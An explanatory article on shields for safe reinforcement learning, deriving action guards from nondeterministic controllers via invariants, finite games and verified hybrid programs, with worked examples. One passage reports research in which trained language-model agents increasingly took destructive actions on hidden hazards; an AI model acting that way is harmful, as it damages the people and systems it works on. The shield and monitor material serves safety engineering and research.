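# Shields for safe exploration in reinforcement learning: deriving action guards from nondeterministic controllers

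## Nondeterministic controllers, guards and safe exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way without doing serious harm. One approach is shielding, in which a designer works out in advance which actions are safe in which situations, and a component called a shield restricts the agent to those actions during and after learning.

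The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a reward function R. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. The agent usually doesn't know P or R at the start and learns about them by acting.

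### Why a penalty is not enough

An agent explores by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that such schemes do nothing to prevent actions that destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. This hardly matters in a simulator, since the programmer can restart the program. Outside a simulator, some outcomes are too harmful to happen even once, so the agent has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them, a requirement set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

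The obvious remedy is to give the agent a large negative reward for every harmful outcome, but this penalty comes only after the harm is done. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argued in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a model-free agent, which learns from experience without a model for predicting what its actions will do, avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They tested this on three Atari games in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift close to the bottom of the screen. One set of agents received a penalty for each catastrophe, which in Pong and Road Runner exceeded anything an agent could earn in a whole episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, which caused more than ten thousand per game, but their rate did not appear to be heading for zero.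 In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause one now and then to relearn it.

In the same experiment, a human, and later a classifier trained on the human's decisions, blocked some agents from taking catastrophic actions. These agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Blocking catastrophic actions therefore worked better than punishing them, but a blocker learned from examples does not guarantee safety.

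Larger penalties do not solve the problem either. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained agents on five simulated control problems with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Training can even make language-model agents, which run code and change files, less safe. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained three open models on harmless requests in which a hidden hazard occasionally made the direct route destructive. GRPO, a widely used training method that maximizes average reward, left every model less safe. For Qwen3-8B, the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm rose from 31.2% to 86.3% on one benchmark. Acting without checking usually succeeded, so the rare disasters had little effect on the average reward. Multiplying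 the negative rewards by four or eight did not fix this, largely because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. A method that gives the worst attempts more weight reduced the figure to zero on that benchmark, but on a second one 66.5% of hazardous episodes still ended in harm.

If an agent must never take certain actions, the direct solution is to make them unavailable. Designers often do this by hand, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A nondeterministic controller does this systematically.

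### Controllers that leave the choice open

A nondeterministic controller is a function C that maps each state s to a set C(s) of allowed actions, whereas an ordinary controller fixes one action for each state. It leaves the choice among the allowed actions to something else, here the learning agent, and assigns them no probabilities, unlike a random policy. Other authors use the terms control envelope, permissive strategy or multi-strategy.

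The guard of an action is the condition on the current state under which C allows that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on shielding, gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 liters. The guard for opening the inlet valve is that the level is at most 93 liters, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and may let in two liters each second. A list of guards, one per action, contains the same information as the function C, and authors use the two interchangeably.

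*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical advantage of leaving the choice open. Safety usually concerns a small part of what a controller does, so an engineer can verify a small nondeterministic controller once and then run any number of specialized controllers restricted to the actions it allows, including ones too complex to verify directly. The guards also stay valid when the reward changes, since they do not depend on it.

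A shield applies the guards while the agent runs, either before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield computes C(s) first and offers the agent only those actions. In the software that *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents, the training program receives a mask at every step, which is a row of true-or-false values with one entry per action. A post-shield passes on the agent's choice if it lies in C(s) and otherwise substitutes a fallback action from C(s). Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to turn either form into the other. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged make up a pre-shield, and a pre-shield together with a rule for replacing forbidden choices makes a post-shield. The two are equivalent for safety but affect learning differently. Most authors use "post-shield" to describe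 only the shield's position between the agent and its surroundings, so a post-shield can also run during training, but Brorholt and colleagues reserve the term for a shield that the designer adds after training.

### Three conditions and an induction

Guards that ruled out only actions whose next state is unsafe would intervene too late. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, because one step before the fall there may be no action left that prevents it. The guards therefore refer to a controllable invariant I, a set of safe states in each of which some action is certain to keep the system inside I. This set is usually smaller than the set of all safe states. Game theorists call the largest controllable invariant the winning region.

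Post(s, a) is the set of all next states with nonzero probability when the agent takes action a in state s. The guard of a holds in s exactly when Post(s, a) ⊆ I, that is, when every possible next state lies in the invariant I. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one, so shields that tolerate a small probability of harm need other definitions.

For the resulting controller to be safe, three conditions must hold. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, have their software generate them from the designer's specification, as formulas to prove:

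1. The invariant implies safety: every state in I is a safe state.
2. Allowed actions preserve the invariant: if s is in I and a is in C(s), then Post(s, a) ⊆ I.
3. Some action is always allowed: if s is in I, then C(s) is not empty.

Every state needs an allowed action. Otherwise, a controller could trivially preserve any invariant by forbidding every action. This would not make a real system safe, since a car at speed keeps rolling even when its controller allows nothing. The requirement also ensures that a post-shield always has a fallback action. If a designer computes the guards from I by the rule above, preservation holds by construction, and every state has an allowed action exactly when I is controllable. If an engineer writes the guards as formulas, both conditions need a proof.

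If the conditions hold and the system starts in a state s₀ in I, then any policy that chooses only allowed actions keeps the system safe forever. The proof is by induction over steps. The initial state s₀ is in I by assumption. If the state sₜ at step t is in I, then at least one action is allowed there, and the policy chooses some aₜ in C(sₜ). Allowed actions preserve the invariant, so every possible next state sₜ₊₁ is also in I. Every state of the run is therefore in I, and the run is safe because I contains only safe states.

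This argument holds however the policy picks its actions. The policy may be random, half trained, fully trained or even adversarial, and it may change between steps, so the guarantee covers exploration as well as later use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives a version of the argument for a post-shield, with the inductive step split into two cases. If the learned action leads to a state from which a backup controller can recover, the shield lets it through. If not, the backup controller acts, and by the definition of a recoverable state its action leads to another recoverable state.

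A shield could keep a car safe by never letting it move, so shields are also judged by their permissiveness, the freedom they leave the agent. Permissiveness depends on the choice of I. If two sets are controllable invariants then so is their union, because each state can keep using the action that worked in its own set. There is therefore a largest controllable invariant, and the guards computed from it are maximally permissive, meaning that they block no policy that is already safe. They block only actions that may lead outside this invariant, to a state from which no policy can rule out a violation. Heck and colleagues stress how convenient it is that checking single steps ensures safety over whole runs without excluding any safe policy.

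### A vehicle in front of a wall

The recipe can be applied to a small example, a vehicle with d free cells left before a wall and a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. At each step the agent chooses "faster" or "slower", which raises or lowers the speed by one, and the vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. At speed 2, "faster" leaves the speed unchanged, as does "slower" at speed 0. The vehicle has crashed if d falls below 0.

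We find the largest controllable invariant by starting with all states in which the vehicle has not crashed and repeatedly removing any state from which every action leads outside the set. The first pass removes only (d=0, v=2), where "slower" reduces the speed to 1 and moves the vehicle one cell into the wall, and "faster" moves it two. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one where a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does. A second pass removes nothing, because every remaining state has an action that avoids both a crash and (d=0, v=2). The invariant is therefore every uncrashed state except (d=0, v=2). We then derive the guards by checking which actions keep the vehicle in the invariant from each state.

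| Speed v | Smallest d in the invariant | Smallest d that allows "slower" | Smallest d that allows "faster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In state (d=2, v=1), "faster" raises the speed to 2 and takes the vehicle to (d=0, v=2), where it is touching the wall but has not hit it. A guard that checked only for a crash at the next step would therefore allow the action. The correct guard forbids it, because it requires three free cells for "faster" at speed 1. "Slower" is allowed everywhere in the invariant, which makes it a natural fallback action.

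The most reckless agent possible always chooses "faster". If it starts at (d=5, v=0) under a guard that checks for crashes only one step ahead, it passes through (4, 1) and (2, 2) to (0, 2), where both actions crash. With the guards in the table it also reaches (2, 2), but there the post-shield substitutes "slower", and the vehicle continues through (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a standstill at (0, 0). The shield allows "faster" again at (1, 0), where moving forward one cell is safe. It never intervenes when three or more cells are free.

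The example also shows why penalties and last-minute interventions struggle. The agent makes the fatal decision at (2, 2), but the penalty comes a step later, for whatever it does in (0, 2). Saunders and colleagues limited their experiments to "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which an overseer can still prevent just before they happen, and acknowledged that avoiding others requires much more understanding of the environment. A crash from (0, 2) is one of these harder cases, and the invariant provides the foresight needed to avoid it. A faster system needs more foresight. Braking from speed v takes (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so a vehicle moving at speed 10 would need 45 free cells. The same quadratic growth appears in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning.

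### What the proof takes for granted

Every step of the argument used Post(s, a), the set of states that can come next, and that set comes from a model. Control engineers call the model of the physical system and its surroundings the plant. The proof covers only behavior that the plant includes, so Feng and colleagues' safety theorem applies only to a "compatible" environment, one in which the plant permits every transition that can really occur. The model need not be exact. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields from a coarse abstraction without probabilities, which may include behavior the real system never shows, provided it omits none that matters. Even with a faithful model, a shield can guarantee only properties that the model describes. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, a shield can keep a system out of every state marked as a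 collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes sometimes slip, so that "slower" leaves the speed unchanged. In state (d=1, v=2) the table allows "slower", but if the brakes slip, the vehicle moves two cells and hits the wall. The induction is correct, but the plant it assumes omits slipping. The designer can add slipping to the plant. However, if the brakes may slip any number of times in a row, no moving vehicle is certain to stop, so the largest invariant shrinks to the states with speed 0 and the shield never lets the vehicle start. If the designer can establish that the brakes never slip twice in a row, the vehicle can drive again, and its worst-case braking distance from speed 2 is four cells instead of one.

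## A robot against an adversary: guards from a finite game

A brake that sometimes slips acts like an opponent in a game, because the driver chooses "slower" and then something outside the driver's control determines what the vehicle does. When a model has finitely many states, treating the problem as a game gives an exact method for computing guards. The players are the system, which is the part the designer controls, and the environment, which is everything else. The system wins if the whole run obeys the designer's rule no matter how the environment plays. Probabilities still do not matter, since the environment may always pick the worst outcome that the model permits.

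*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) combined such games with reinforcement learning two years before the first paper on shielded learning. Its main example has two robots on an N-by-N grid that take turns to move one cell up, down, left or right. The environment robot must move on its turn, while the system robot may stay where it is. They start in different cells, and the system robot must never share a cell with the environment robot.

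### Removing the losing states

A state of this game consists of both robots' positions and whose turn it is. To find the winning region, we start with all states in which the robots occupy different cells and repeatedly remove losing states, as we did for the vehicle in front of the wall. A state is losing if it is the environment's turn and at least one move leads outside the remaining set, or if it is the system's turn and every move does.

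The first pass removes every state in which the environment robot is about to move and stands next to the system robot, because the environment robot could step onto it. The second pass removes nothing, because the system robot can always stay put when the other robot is not beside it and step away when it is, even from a corner. The guard therefore allows a move if the system robot ends up neither on the other robot's cell nor next to it.

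This leaves N²(N²−1) states in which the system moves and 4N(N−1) fewer in which the environment moves. A 10-by-10 grid therefore has 9,900 + 9,540 = 19,440 states, the figure Wen and colleagues report.

### From a written rule to a game

Designers usually write their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds time operators to "and", "or" and "not". Xp means that p holds at the next step, Gp that it holds at every step from now on, and Fp that it holds at some step, now or later. A formula is a safety rule if every run that violates it does so within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can satisfy it. "Never collide" is a safety rule, but "eventually reach the charger" is not, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still do so.

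Enforcing some safety rules requires memory. In the water-tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. For opening, the rule in LTL is G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)). Whether the valve may close now therefore depends on when it opened as well as on the water level. The construction handles this in four steps.

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the action and the observation at each step and enters an error state at the first violation. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states: closed and free to open, open for one second, open for two, open and free to close, closed for one second, and closed for two.
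2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the tank can do. It has 100 states, one for each liter of water level. With the valve open the level rises by zero to two liters per second, and with the valve closed it falls by zero to one.
3. Combine the two into a product game, whose states are pairs of one state from each automaton. That gives 600 pairs, and with one error state and one "paradise" state the game has 602. The game enters paradise when the tank does something that the abstraction rules out, and this counts as a win for the system. The guards only have to work if the abstraction is right.
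4. Remove the losing states as before, and allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

Suppose the valve is open and free to close, and the level is between three and four liters. Closing it would cause no violation now or in the next two seconds. But the valve would have to stay closed for three seconds, in which the level could fall by three liters into the lowest band, which counts as dry. The solution therefore blocks "close" until the level reaches four liters.

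The removal takes little time for the size of the game. The translation can take much longer, because for an arbitrary safety formula the time may grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Wen and colleagues point out that this growth is avoided if the rule constrains only the first state and each pair of successive steps, as "never collide" does. The whole computation then takes time proportional to the number of transitions and the length of the formula.

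### Learning inside the allowed moves

The result is a nondeterministic controller. Wen and colleagues also let it have finite memory, in which case the allowed actions depend on the memory as well as the state. They say that one controller includes another if, from every initial state, it can produce all of the other's runs. They call a winning controller permissive if it includes every memoryless winning strategy, and maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy, with or without memory.

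For a safety rule, the guards computed from the winning region are maximally permissive, so a learner restricted to the allowed moves can still achieve as much reward as any correct strategy.

The method of Wen and colleagues deletes all other moves from the game and lets a learning algorithm loose on what is left. The designer doesn't need to know the reward in advance. The robot discovers it while moving, for example from a human operator's ratings. They use maximin-Q learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each allowed action on the assumption that the opponent always replies in the most damaging way. For the two robots, the correct values satisfy

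Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · minₑ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where e ranges over the opponent's replies, s′ is the state after the reply, and a′ ranges over the actions that the controller allows in s′.

Every run obeys the rule, both during and after learning, provided that the game describes the real surroundings correctly. The learned strategy also converges to the best of all winning strategies if the rule has the simple step-by-step form and the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge are met, such as trying every action repeatedly. "Best" means the highest discounted reward in the worst case, so another strategy might earn more against an opponent that moves at random.

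In the experiments, the system robot earned a reward of 1 whenever its move ended diagonally next to the other robot, which is about as close as the guard allows. With γ = 0.9, a robot that needs k moves before its first reward can earn at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ. On the 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which match this bound for k from 0 to 3, so the learned strategy was optimal.

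Computing and learning times grew quickly with the size of the grid. For a 3-by-3 grid, the restricted game had 120 states, and a laptop computed the controller in 0.1 seconds and learned the strategy in 4.3 seconds. For a 10-by-10 grid, computing the controller took 300 seconds and learning the strategy took 772 seconds, with more than 15 million learning steps. The controller took 3,000 times as long to compute for a game with 162 times as many states.

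### Why "eventually" breaks the method

All of this depends on the rule being a safety rule. Wen and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise, using an example game with two states and no opponent. In state s₀, the robot earns 10 per step and may stay or leave for s₁, where it earns nothing. The rule is that the robot must eventually visit s₁.

If the robot starts in s₀ with γ = 0.9, staying there forever would earn 100 but break the rule. Leaving after any fixed number of steps obeys the rule but earns less than 100, and leaving one step later always earns a little more. A strategy with finite memory can count only up to some limit, so a strategy with a higher limit beats it. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal strategy needs infinite memory. With discounted rewards, however, no optimal strategy exists, because every run that obeys the rule leaves s₀ at some finite step and would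 have earned more by leaving later.

For the same reason, there is no maximally permissive controller. Such a controller would have to include every strategy that eventually leaves, whether after ten steps or a thousand. It would therefore have to allow staying at every step, which would also allow staying forever. Safety rules do not have this problem because any run that breaks one does so at a definite step, where a guard can block it.

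A designer can still compute a controller that is permissive but not maximally so. Every strategy it allows is correct, but it may exclude the best ones. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding a second rule to the robot game, which requires the system robot to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, provided that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. The learned values were lower than before, even though the optimal reward should barely change, since the robot can put off each visit for as long as it likes.

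One remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns the rule back into a safety rule. On a 3-by-3 grid, the system robot had to keep returning to either of two corners. Wen and colleagues added a counter for the moves since the robot's last visit to either corner and required the count to stay below a limit.

| Limit on the counter | Highest learned reward (at most 10) | Learning time in seconds |
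|---|---|---|
| None (permissive controller) | 5.74 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 |

Even the tightest deadline gave more reward than the controller without a deadline, and learning took no longer. Longer deadlines increased the reward further, though each extra move added less than the one before. They also made learning slower, because the counter becomes part of the state and multiplies the size of the game.

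### From games to shields

Wen and colleagues put the whole task into the game, including everything that matters only for the reward. This is impractical for an agent that sees camera images or uses a neural network. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues separated safety from reward. They solve a game that contains only what the safety rule needs, and a shield then applies the resulting guards to an agent that may perceive and learn in any way. The idea of attaching a shield to a running system dates from 2015, but its inventors had not designed it for learning agents. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the amount of computation a shield requires depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on the parts of the state that are irrelevant to safety.

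Besides safety, they prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action might lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterward. This guarantee is limited because a coarse abstraction is consistent with many environments, so the shield may block actions that would be harmless in the real one.

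Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge under a shield, because the shield and the MDP together form a larger MDP. This argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the original MDP's. In the water tank, its observations must include the time since the valve last changed, or the same water level will seem to permit different actions at different times. A post-shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

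The shields in the experiments took seconds to compute:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, three seconds per valve setting | under 1 s |

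The car example shows that a shield may need little information. The car moves on a map of 480 by 480 pixels, and the agent controls it with a neural network that receives its exact position and heading. The shield receives only which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training.

In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the agent learned from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke these rules and scored as well as an agent without a shield. But the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which a designer cannot do outside a game. The conference version of the paper replaced Seaquest with a maze modeled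 on Pac-Man. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for the maze in under seven seconds, and the shielded agent cleared it from the first episode on.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that gives a common framework for different kinds of shields, still uses this construction, building both pre-shields and post-shields for safety games from the maximally permissive strategy.

### Shields for eventual goals

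A shield for safety rules does not ensure that anything useful ever happens. A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, and since 2025 several groups have built shields for such rules. The more modest approach is to keep the goal possible at all times. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use a restricted class of formulas called GR(1). These have the form "if the environment keeps doing its part, the system keeps reaching its goals", together with safety rules for both sides. For this class, a computer can solve the game in polynomial time. The shield blocks any action that would let the environment permanently prevent the goals, but the agent can still put off reaching them forever, so liveness is, as they put it, "strictly not enforced".

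One example from Georgescu and colleagues is a pump in a mine, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always eventually clear, no winning strategy existed, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row. Solving the game exposes assumptions about the environment that a hand-written controller would have left unstated.

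They then tested what happens when high water and methane do occur together. An agent with a fixed shield, which had followed all the rules in training, now failed every time. Another agent had a shield that detected the broken assumption, weakened the rule to "pump when the water is high and there is no methane", and solved the game again. This second agent followed the repaired rules every time. Its average reward was −765, compared with −1,018 for a fixed controller built from the same rules, which shows the benefit of letting the agent choose among the allowed actions.

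The more ambitious approach is to make the agent reach the goal. It builds on strategy templates, which *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) introduced as a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies. A template places three kinds of conditions on moves. The system must never make an unsafe move, and it may make a "co-live" move only finitely many times. The third kind uses a "live group", a set of moves that lead toward the goal. If a run keeps returning to the states where these moves start, the system must keep making moves from the group. In the game with s₀ and s₁, the template is one live group containing only the move that leaves s₀, so the robot may stay in s₀ for any finite time.

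Templates are maximally permissive for safety rules, but for liveness goals, which the system must reach infinitely often, they still leave out some winning strategies. In one example, the system can go to the goal directly or take a detour through a state where the opponent moves. One winning strategy tries the detour first and goes directly only if the opponent sends it back. If the opponent never sends it back, the strategy never makes the direct move that the template requires, so the template excludes it.

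*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turned templates into a post-shield for policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe move to zero. It counts how often the agent has made each co-live move and lowers that move's probability as the count grows. For each live group, it counts how often the agent could have made one of the group's moves but did not, and raises the probabilities of those moves by this count times an enforcement parameter η. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and removes any move whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

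Suppose the learned policy in s₀ stays with probability 0.99 and leaves with probability 0.01, with η = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After ten stays, leaving has a weight of 0.01 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.01 against 0.99 for staying, so the robot leaves with probability of about one half. After 188 stays, the probability of staying has fallen to the threshold of 0.05, so the shield removes staying and the robot must leave. With a smaller η, the robot leaves later and earns more. No setting is optimal, but the reward can come as close as desired to that of the unshielded policy.

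The paper proves this in general for discounted rewards if the goal is achievable from every state. For average rewards over an infinite run, the proof also requires that the agent can get from every state to every other, because otherwise reaching the goal might permanently cut it off from the reward. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

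In an experiment on 383 randomly generated grids, a shield was added to a robot that had learned to maximize reward, so that it would also keep visiting a goal region. The shielded robot visited the goal much more often than one that earned a similar average reward but reached the goal only occasionally, by acting more randomly. In a simulated moon landing, a policy that had learned only to touch down safely landed on the marked pad once it had the shield. Both experiments added the shield to a finished policy, so the results do not cover exploration during training. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to games in which both players move at the same time.

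### The cost of a large state space

The main obstacle for all of these methods is the number of states. Each new quantity that a safety rule depends on multiplies the size of the game, as does each automaton that tracks past events. For example, adding a third robot to the 10-by-10 grid would multiply the number of states by about a hundred.

Limits on motion can add especially many states, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) explains. If the state records only a car's position, a speed limit involves the last two positions, because speed is the difference between them. A limit on acceleration involves three positions, and a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, involves four. The obvious solution is to treat each sequence of four positions as one state, but on a road with 100 positions this makes 100 million states.

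Cano and colleagues reduce this in two ways without making the shield less permissive. First, they store one position fewer, since the candidate for the next position completes the sequence. That leaves a million sequences of three positions in the example, and they prove that shorter sequences are not enough in general. Second, they solve the limits in order. Once the algorithm has found which movements lead to a violation of the speed limit, it doesn't need to examine the accelerations that follow them. Both methods substantially reduced the computation in their experiments.

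Another way is to split the model into connected parts and compute their shields in parallel, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does for agents that cannot see the full state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* identifies the main obstacle to practical use as the lack of software that connects the solvers for such games with the usual tools for training agents, rather than size.

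## A train that must stop in time: guards from a verified controller

A solver for finite games works through a list of states, but a train's states can't be listed because its position and speed can take any real value. For systems like this, an engineer can write the nondeterministic controller as a short program and prove it safe for all states at once. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for such proofs. Its programs, called hybrid programs, combine discrete decisions with differential equations.

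Feng and colleagues introduce the logic with a train at position x with speed v, which must never pass position e. The controller either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and it decides again within T seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if a guard holds: the remaining distance e − x must be at least vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B). The first two terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

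### The program and its proof

The model consists of two hybrid programs, one for the controller and one for the plant:

- Ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e) ; a := A)
- Plant: t := 0 ; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

| Operator | Effect | Use in the train model |
|---|---|---|
| a := −B | Assigns a value to a variable | Sets the acceleration |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true, otherwise abandons the run | Expresses the guard |
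| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β | Leaves the choice between braking and accelerating open |
| α ; β | Runs α, then β | Lets the train move after each decision |
| {x′ = v, … & Q} | Follows the differential equations for any length of time during which Q stays true | Describes the motion |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero | Allows any number of decisions |

In the plant, t is a clock, and the condition t ≤ T means that the controller must make a new decision within T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 means that braking can stop the train but cannot make it roll backward.

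The formula to prove is Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe. Safe means x ≤ e. Init requires that A, B and T are positive and that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes at once. Square brackets around a program mean "after every run", and the angle brackets in ⟨α⟩P mean "after at least one run of α". The formula therefore means that a train that can initially stop in time never passes e, whichever allowed actions the controller picks and however often it decides. The plant may stop at any moment up to T, so "every run" also covers the time between decisions. The letters stand for arbitrary real numbers, so one proof covers every train that fits the model.

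The proof needs a controllable invariant, and the condition Init can serve as one. It implies safety, because v²/(2B) is never negative. The controller also preserves it. If the train braked now, it would stop at the point x + v²/(2B). While the train brakes, this point stays fixed, because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the train travels. While the train accelerates, the point moves forward at the rate v(1 + A/B), so it is furthest along after the full T seconds. The left side of the guard is the point's position at that moment, so the guard keeps it from passing e. Some action is always allowed, because braking has no guard. In dL, this condition is written Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true, where Inv is the invariant.

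An engineer can carry out such a proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step against the rules of dL. Feng and colleagues point out that a computer can decide all the conditions if the differential equations have polynomial solutions and the model contains no unknown functions. The train model has no unknown functions, and its solution is polynomial because the train's position is a quadratic function of time.

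### The guard in numbers

Suppose that A = 1 and B = 2, in meters per second squared, that the controller decides every second, and that the train moves at 20 meters per second. The train needs 20²/4 = 100 meters to stop if it brakes now, and 20 + 0.5 + 21²/4 = 130.75 meters if it first accelerates for one second. With 120 meters left, the controller must brake, because after a second of acceleration the train would have 99.5 meters left but would need 110.25 to stop.

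With 140 meters left, both actions are allowed. If the agent accelerates, the train moves at 21 meters per second with 119.5 meters left. The guard now requires 142.5 meters for acceleration, so the agent has to brake. After eight seconds of braking, the speed is 5 meters per second and 15.5 meters remain. The guard now requires only 14.5 meters, so the agent may accelerate again.

In this model, the guard blocks acceleration only when accelerating for the full T seconds would leave the train unable to stop before e.

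### From the program's text to a shield

Once an engineer has proved the formula, a computer can derive the shield from the text of the controller. Feng and colleagues first define the set of actions, in which each action records the choices that fix one run of the program:

- An assignment such as a := A, or a test ?Q, leaves nothing to choose and contributes a set with a single element.
- For α ; β, an action is a pair, with one choice for α and one for β.
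- For α ∪ β, an action consists of the label "left" or "right" and a choice for the program on that side.

The train's controller has one element on the left of ∪ and one pair on the right, so there are two actions, "brake" and "accelerate".

A lemma then provides the other two parts of the shield. For any controller without loops, differential equations or quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), there is a computable monitor that takes a state and an action and returns "true" exactly when the program has a run that makes those choices. In effect, the monitor runs the program with the agent's choices filled in and checks each test on the way. In the example with 120 meters left, it returns "true" for "brake" and "false" for "accelerate", because the guard for accelerating fails when 130.75 exceeds 120.

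The lemma also guarantees a computable fallback policy, which returns an allowed action for every state in the invariant. This depends on the proof that some action is always allowed. A solver for arithmetic formulas could in principle find the fallback action while the system runs, but tools require the designer to name one because this is faster. This takes little extra work, since anyone who proves that an action is always available has to know which one it is ("brake" for the train).

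ModelPlex, a tool within KeYmaera X, derives monitors automatically. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a question in dL: does the controller have a run that leads from the old values of the variables to the new ones? If a⁺ is the acceleration that the agent has chosen, the question for the train is ⟨Ctrl⟩(a = a⁺). A computer cannot easily evaluate this as it stands, because it would have to search through the program's choices. ModelPlex therefore applies the rules of the logic until no program is left:

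1. A choice becomes "or", so the formula splits into a braking part and an accelerating part.
2. A test becomes "and", so the accelerating part now includes the guard.
3. An assignment replaces the variable by its value, which leaves −B = a⁺ in the first part and A = a⁺ in the second.

The result is a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e). The complete monitor also checks that the controller has left the position and speed unchanged. Along with the formula, ModelPlex produces a proof that the controller allows every action the monitor accepts. The monitor may reject an allowed action, which reduces performance but not safety.

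Deciding whether a formula of this kind holds for all real numbers can take doubly exponential time, but this isn't done while the train is running. The only step done then is evaluating the formula for one state, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. To keep rounding errors from turning "false" into "true", Mitsch and Platzer store each number as an interval that is certain to contain it and accept an action only if the inequality holds for the whole interval.

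Their method ends with a formula, which a programmer still has to turn into machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the dL model to the executable program. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.
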